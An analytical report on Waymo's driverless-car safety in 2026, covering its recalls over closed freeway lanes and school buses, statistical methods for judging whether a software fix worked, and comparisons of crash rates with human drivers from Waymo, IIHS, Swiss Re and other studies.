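On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One, for closed freeway lanes, included Waymo's newer, sixth-generation system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. The other was for junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. That recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*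 (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes and was keeping its driverless cars off all freeways in the meantime. Before they can return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that they can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Until then, it can test there with a trained specialist in the car. The school bus query also remains open.

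### Why a tested fix can fail

The school bus hotfix stopped the software from prioritizing other vehicles' progress over waiting for the bus. But the car in Austin on 12 January passed the bus because the remote agent gave it a wrong answer. Replaying every incident from the previous autumn would not have tested for this failure, even if the new software had handled them all correctly.

In both failures, a car broke the same rule: stay stopped until the bus turns off its lights and folds in its stop arm. Engineers therefore need to test whether the car follows that rule under as many conditions as they can, not only whether they have fixed the latest cause. They could vary the direction from which the car approaches, hide the bus's lights behind a van, point the cameras at a low sun, or have the remote agent give the wrong answer.

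Freeway closures vary even more, because crews can arrange cones, signs and lorries differently each night. The June recall notice shows why better recognition alone would not be enough, since a car that recognises a line of cones may still drive through it if the software gives more weight to avoiding something else. Waymo has not said publicly whether the autumn entries had the same causes as those in the spring. If they did, the June software was too weak a remedy; otherwise, its tests covered too few kinds of closure.

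Cars running the same software also tend to repeat each other's mistakes, which may be why seven entered closed lanes on one day in May and five on one day in April. People who come to a confusing set of cones make different choices, and most probably stay out. When one car enters a closure, the company should expect others to follow within hours. It could reduce the harm by automatically routing the whole fleet away from that stretch of road until someone has reviewed the event.

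Such errors can go on for a long time without noticeably affecting the crash rate. A fleet driving two million miles a week covers about 104 million miles a year. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 80 reported injuries at the rate Kalra and Paddock used. If the fleet also passes 100 school buses illegally in a year, and one such pass in 1,000 injures a child, the expected number of injuries rises by 0.1, far too little to detect among normal yearly variation.

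Peña's comparison with human drivers is relevant to whether Waymo's cars are safer overall, but it can't show whether the school bus fix worked. The Safety Board's comparison with how often people pass school buses illegally is more relevant. If people do it more often than Waymo's cars, replacing human drivers with those cars might still reduce the danger to children. But Waymo's notice doesn't give the rates, and bad human driving is a weak excuse for a known fault that an update can remove.

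### Whether monitoring caught the problems in time

Waymo calls its November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". Its notices report no collisions in either the school bus case or the freeway case, so a defender of Waymo can say that monitoring worked, because it found the faults before they hurt anyone.

Waymo found a school bus event through its own monitoring, although police had issued no citation for it, and engineers traced the cause within weeks. In May the company restricted freeway driving one day after the seven entries, more than five months before California required it to.

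Waymo responded much more slowly to the school bus problem. The committee ordered the hotfix 38 days after the first known event, and it took another 18 days to reach every car. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in those eight weeks. Waymo's notice mentions no temporary limits on driving near schools when children were getting on and off buses, although the company used such limits for floods and freeways.

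The lack of injuries is also weak evidence that the errors were harmless. If 24 cars enter closed lanes without a collision, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of a collision is below about 12% per entry. The true limit is higher, because cars that entered the same closure faced much the same conditions and so aren't independent trials. For the 12 school bus citations, the same calculation gives a limit of 22%. Waymo filed its recall over hand signals after a collision.

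Monitoring also recorded repeat failures more than it prevented them. Waymo's cars returned to freeways in the summer with software the company had judged good enough, and at least eight of them then entered closed lanes in just over five weeks. Waymo already knew what to look for by then, so the weakness was probably in how it had decided the fix was ready.

### Measuring a fix by encounters and violations

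To find out whether a fix works, a company needs to know how often its cars met the situation as well as how often they got it wrong. For school buses, an encounter is any time a car comes to a bus with its stop arm out, and a violation is any time the car passes it. Suppose the records show:

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|--|--|--|
| Encounters | 6,000 | 40,000 |
| Violations | 12 | 20 |
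| Violation rate | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,000 |

The rate of violations fell by three-quarters after the fix, although most of the violations came after it, as in NHTSA's count. Since 87% of the encounters also came after the fix, about 28 of the 32 violations should have too if the fix had made no difference. Only 20 did, and the chance of seeing 20 or fewer would then be less than 1 in 2,000.

NHTSA's finding therefore doesn't prove that Waymo's hotfix was useless. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it. The regulator opened its query almost a year later, and the fleet had grown by then. But a lower rate can still be too high. The cars in this example pass one in every 2,000 buses they meet, and a larger fleet would meet more buses.

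The company should therefore set a target before it releases the fix. If the target is fewer than one violation in 10,000 encounters, the cars have to meet about 30,000 stopped buses without a violation to show it with 95% confidence. One violation raises that to about 47,000. A fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses each school day would need 30 school days to reach 30,000. It could rule out the old rate of 1 in 500 in two days, after 1,500 encounters without a violation. If the company stopped counting then, it would know that the fix had helped, but not whether the cars met the target.

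Of the fixes in Waymo's recall notices, the school bus hotfix comes closest to a demonstrated success, judged only on the fault it was meant to repair. Police issued 12 citations for that fault over about 37 weekdays, or roughly one every three days. Waymo listed no more citations between the end of installation and the recall notice, a period of about 11 school days, excluding Thanksgiving week. At the old rate, police would have issued three or four in that time, and the chance of none would have been about 3%.

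That is fairly good evidence that the hotfix corrected the original fault, but it isn't conclusive, because Waymo decided which citations were related to the fault, and some may have arrived after it filed the notice. A successful fix is also consistent with what NHTSA found later, since the cars could still pass buses for other reasons.

The count of encounters must not depend only on the car's own software. A car that fails to recognise a school bus may log neither an encounter nor a violation, so the recorded violation rate would leave out the worst failures. Cameras on the buses would give an independent count, and school districts could report violations directly to the regulator. The company should also report results by type of situation, because thousands of easy encounters from behind a bus could hide a high violation rate at side streets.

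Comparing the old and new software during a staged release is fairer than comparing the weeks before and after a fix, which may differ in weather or school holidays. While Waymo was installing the hotfix, cars with both versions were on the road. Suppose each group met 4,000 stopped buses, and the old version had eight violations and the new one none. If the two were equally likely to fail, the chance of all eight falling on the old version would be 1 in 256. A company can collect this data during the days that installation takes anyway, but it shouldn't leave a dangerous fault in half its fleet just to get it.

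For freeways, engineers should count closures instead of cars, because three cars that enter the same closure are mostly repeating one error. To show that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to handle about 3,000 different closures correctly, which would take 150 nights at 20 closures a night. Keeping driverless cars off freeways prevents new entries but also stops Waymo from collecting this evidence with them, so it has to use cars with a specialist at the wheel. The specialist will take over if the car heads for the cones, and engineers must count that as a failure if a simulation shows that the software would have driven through.

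## Crash rates compared with human drivers

Counting encounters and violations can show whether one fix worked. To find out whether driverless cars are safer overall, researchers compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same places. They need only the crash counts and miles driven for both groups, but companies and police count crashes differently, and most companies don't publish their driverless miles.

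### The Standing General Order

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes since 2021, currently under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A company must report a crash on a public road in the United States if its automated system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. It has five days to do so if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It must report less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the driverless car was the only vehicle involved or hit something itself. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can bring a fine of up to $27,874 a day.

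NHTSA uses the order to look for defects. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it declined to add mileage to the reports because this would increase the burden on companies and because the order is "not currently" meant for comparing technologies. It also saw no need for independent verification of each report, though it uses police reports, news stories and complaints to check that companies are reporting what they should. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and could reconsider both decisions in the process.

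### Matching the human drivers

Human crash rates come from police reports and government estimates of traffic. Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison on its website and adjusts the human figures to match its own driving.

The human benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing a fleet's crashed cars per mile with human crashes per mile would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it should.

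Waymo uses human crash data from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

Waymo also corrects for human crashes that nobody reported. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo divides the reported human rate by 0.68. With this correction, Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, compared with about 74% fewer without it. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably biases those comparisons slightly against its own cars.

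The comparison also depends on which outcomes are counted. Minor contacts are the most common, but they are poorly recorded for human drivers. Waymo reports even very slight ones, and in 41% of the collisions it reports, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile an hour. Police records of serious injuries and airbag deployments are more complete.

### Waymo's figures through June 2026

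By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, from which a reader can work out the approximate counts:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
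| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The ranges allow for chance variation in Waymo's crash count. For example, a fleet that records three serious crashes could have a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance. Dividing those limits by the 58 expected from human drivers gives 1% to 15% of the human rate. The ranges don't allow for errors in the human rate, which could matter more for the last two rows.

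Six months earlier, Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles and a 92% reduction in serious-injury crashes, which also works out at three crashes. This means Waymo added no serious-injury crashes to its count over the next 100 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 20. That is impressive, but it may not last, because Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

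The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, instead of the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. But they had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes instead of 169, only 48% fewer. A car has much less control over whether the driver behind hits it than over whether it hits the vehicle ahead.

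Waymo's researchers have published their method for comparing its crash rates with those of human drivers in peer-reviewed papers. Over 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than for human drivers. Their 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types, with the largest reduction at junctions. Peer review is a good check on the method, but reviewers don't check each update to Waymo's website.

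### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 records filed under the Standing General Order between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that weren't on public roads, weren't crashes or happened while a person was driving, and two that lacked a usable description. This left 736 crashes from all companies.

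The researchers read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, rather than estimating how many human crashes went unreported. They ignored the cost of damaged sensors, since an ordinary car has none. They always counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but usually did not count a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. A case was settled if two of the three researchers agreed, and all three discussed the rest.

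Of the crashes, 159 were judged reportable or possibly reportable. Waymo cars without a human driver were involved in 64 of these over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% range 60% to 75%).

The result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers counted as reportable. They judged only 25 of the 64 to be clearly reportable, but cautiously included the doubtful ones too. Counting only the clear cases would give a reduction of 88%, while counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample would make Waymo's rate 83% higher than the human one. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes the researchers judged not reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the clear ones.

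The study found large differences between cities:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference, all crashes | Difference, injury crashes |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −82% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −78% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | No Waymo injuries |

Austin's figure means very little because it is based on two crashes, which are compatible with anything from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that San Francisco's figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable, and the study's data support this. About 53% of the human drivers' crashes that police recorded around San Francisco involved an injury or death, compared with 29% around Phoenix. Human drivers near San Francisco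 may report fewer minor crashes, although Arizona's lower damage threshold for reporting probably explains part of the difference. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's advantage is similar in all three larger samples.

### Why the two sets of figures differ

The institute's 68% includes crashes as minor as a badly dented door, while Waymo's 95% covers only serious injuries and deaths. For injury crashes, their figures are almost the same, at 81% and 82%. To account for unreported crashes, Waymo adds crashes to the human count, while the institute removes crashes from Waymo's count. The figures also cover different periods, and Waymo's latest include more than five times as many miles.

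Despite this agreement, the two estimates of the injury rate for human drivers differ widely in San Francisco. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, the estimates are nearly the same in Phoenix (1.33 and 1.36 per million miles) and Los Angeles (1.69 and 1.75), but in San Francisco Waymo's is 4.56 and the institute's is 1.28. The institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo's cars weren't driving, whereas Waymo gives most weight to the dense streets its cars use.

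Waymo's choice is fairer in principle, because people crash more often per mile on those streets. But Waymo's result in San Francisco depends on the adjustment. With the institute's human rate and Waymo's own correction for unreported crashes, the reduction there would be about 64% instead of 90%. Waymo publishes the data behind the adjustment, so other researchers can check it.

### The insurance claims study with Swiss Re

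Waymo also worked with Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, to compare its liability claims with those for human drivers. These claims, for damage or injuries to other people, mostly leave out crashes in which someone else was clearly at fault, such as when a driver hits a stopped Waymo car.

The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found that Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles in four cities and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

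The insurance claims don't depend on researchers' judgement about which crashes a person would report, but a claim is not the same as a crash. A company with recordings from every side of the car may be better than an ordinary driver at defeating a weak claim, which would lower its number of claims without making its driving safer. In *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026), the American insurers' association NAMIC calls for credible figures on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before insurers price automated miles differently.

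### Mileage, benchmarks and empty cars

Waymo supplies its own mileage, and an inflated total would make its crash rate look too low. Human drivers would have 183 injury crashes in about 49 million miles, so Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold to explain the results. Its website implies about 29 million miles a quarter in California in the first half of 2026, which is roughly in line with the 33.3 million it reported to the state's utilities regulator for the third quarter. Both figures come from Waymo, so comparing them tests only whether they are consistent.

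The companies also write the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify descriptions from every company that files reports. The recorded contact points showed that the driverless vehicle struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the descriptions. Results about which vehicle struck the other are therefore less reliable when they are based on descriptions, as the institute's are. Counts of airbag deployments and injuries are less affected because companies report them in separate fields.

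Another objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect of adding its cars to today's traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are reasonable, but they don't settle whether the cars drive as well as a good driver. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, for example, Waymo's cars would have 64% fewer than careful drivers, compared with 82% fewer than the average.

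Waymo's cars are also newer than most cars on the road, which might explain their better record. The second Swiss Re study compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety features than the average car. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. This answered the objection well at the time, but human drivers now have newer cars than those.

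A harder problem is that driverless cars often travel empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Across companies, Jang found that someone was injured in 14% of the crashes with an empty driverless car, 44% of those with an occupied one and 66% of those with a human driver. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in injuries between driverless and human crashes.

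Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes. That is strong evidence that empty seats don't explain most of the improvement. Having fewer people in the car also spares people the risk of injury, which is a benefit as long as empty trips don't add much traffic. At Waymo's injury rate, its cars could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. But this benefit disappears if the ride replaces a bus journey or is a trip nobody would otherwise have made.

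### Freeways, deaths and harms without a crash

Both comparisons fairly exclude freeways for human drivers and driverless cars alike, so the results can't show how safe driverless cars are at high speed. About 22% of police-reported human crashes in the institute's areas happened on freeways. Waymo has taken its driverless cars off freeways after the cars repeatedly entered closed lanes.

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths, and includes them with serious injuries. In the institute's study, human drivers had about 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. By a rough calculation, Waymo's fleet would have had about six by June at that rate. Its serious-injury category contains only three crashes, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. Three fatal crashes would be weak evidence of an improvement, because a fleet with the human rate would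 have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Having none would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that would be about 1 in 400. Waymo could show how strong the evidence is by publishing the number of fatal crashes, even if it can't yet estimate the reduction precisely.

The fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too, unless driverless crashes are unusually deadly.

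Crash rates leave out some harms. Drawing on their experience leading safety work at the ride-hailing company Lyft, Yarin and Anand (2026) argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that preventing crashes and protecting riders are separate jobs, and that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. Crash rates also leave out harm or danger to people outside the car, such as when a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut, or when self-driving cars illegally passed school buses.

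Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, for example by stopping suddenly in front of others. It does this because police data on human drivers also omit vehicles that made no contact. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it could miss a way in which driverless cars are worse than human drivers. To reveal such problems, companies would need to publish separate rates for blocked emergency vehicles, traffic violations and crashes without contact.

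### Other driverless operators

A good record for Waymo doesn't show that driverless cars in general are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco and found that Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. The exact rates were uncertain because both companies had driven only about a million miles or less, but their cars operated in the same city under the same regulators.

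Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable or possibly reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars and ten involving Zoox cars, though the Zoox count includes crashes with a driver on board. They could not calculate comparable rates for either company because only Waymo published the driverless mileage they needed, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Without that mileage, the counts do not show whether Cruise or Zoox cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

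Jang's study compares types of crash, so it doesn't need mileage data. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 19% to 56% as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times they were rear-ended. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Without Waymo, the ratio was about one to seven, but there were so few crashes that the true ratio could be anywhere from zero to nearly one half.

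This suggests that other companies' cars may also be good at not running into the vehicle ahead. It doesn't show that they crash less often. A car that brakes too abruptly would also have a low ratio, because more drivers would hit it from behind.

Tesla's safety is difficult to judge because the available figures mix different kinds of driving. Motorhead (2026) argues in a critical blog post, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, that crashes have risen faster than mileage for both Tesla's supervised system and its robotaxis. The post counts 950 airbag crashes with Tesla's driver-assistance systems between January and September 2026, most of them on highways. This count is a reason to look closely at Tesla's claims of far fewer major collisions, but neither is a fair comparison with human drivers, because owners choose when to switch the system on and are supposed to prevent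 its mistakes. To judge Tesla's driverless cars, researchers would need crash and mileage figures that separate them from cars with a safety monitor. NHTSA adds that, in past filings, some companies have reported driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, and the reverse.

The Standing General Order doesn't cover driving in China. To compare Baidu's cars with human drivers, researchers would need the cars' driverless mileage, complete crash reports and human crash rates for the Chinese cities where they operate. Without these, Baidu's hundreds of millions of kilometres don't show whether its service is safer than human driving.

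Waymo's results in city traffic can't show whether driverless lorries are safer than lorries driven by people. Lorries spend much of their time on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile than in cities but happen at higher speeds, and a loaded lorry can do far more damage than a taxi. Researchers would have to compare driverless lorries with human-driven lorries of similar weight on the same routes.

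### What a low crash rate shows about the testing

Waymo's crash record is good evidence that its software, sensors, operating limits, remote staff and safety reviews work together safely. It is also evidence that Waymo's release process doesn't often approve dangerous software, which would probably have caused more injuries by now. About 37% of the miles were driven in the first half of 2026, so the record doesn't come mainly from old versions.

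The crash record can't show how much each part of the testing contributed to safety. Suppose simulation catches 80 of every 100 dangerous faults before release, and track tests and test drivers catch 15 of the remaining 20. Five faults reach the public. If simulation catches only 40 and the later tests catch 55 of the other 60, five still reach the public. The crash rate could be the same in both cases, although simulation is half as effective in the second. A company could also release many faulty versions and still have few crashes because it avoids difficult roads.

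Cruise and Waymo both tested with drivers on board and used remote staff, so these methods alone are not enough. To measure what each method contributes, a company would have to record which test first found each fault and whether a later test would have caught it anyway. Waymo already compares its predictions with how its cars perform after launch. If it published both, and the predictions proved accurate over many releases and in new cities, that would be much better evidence that the tests behind them work than a low crash rate alone.
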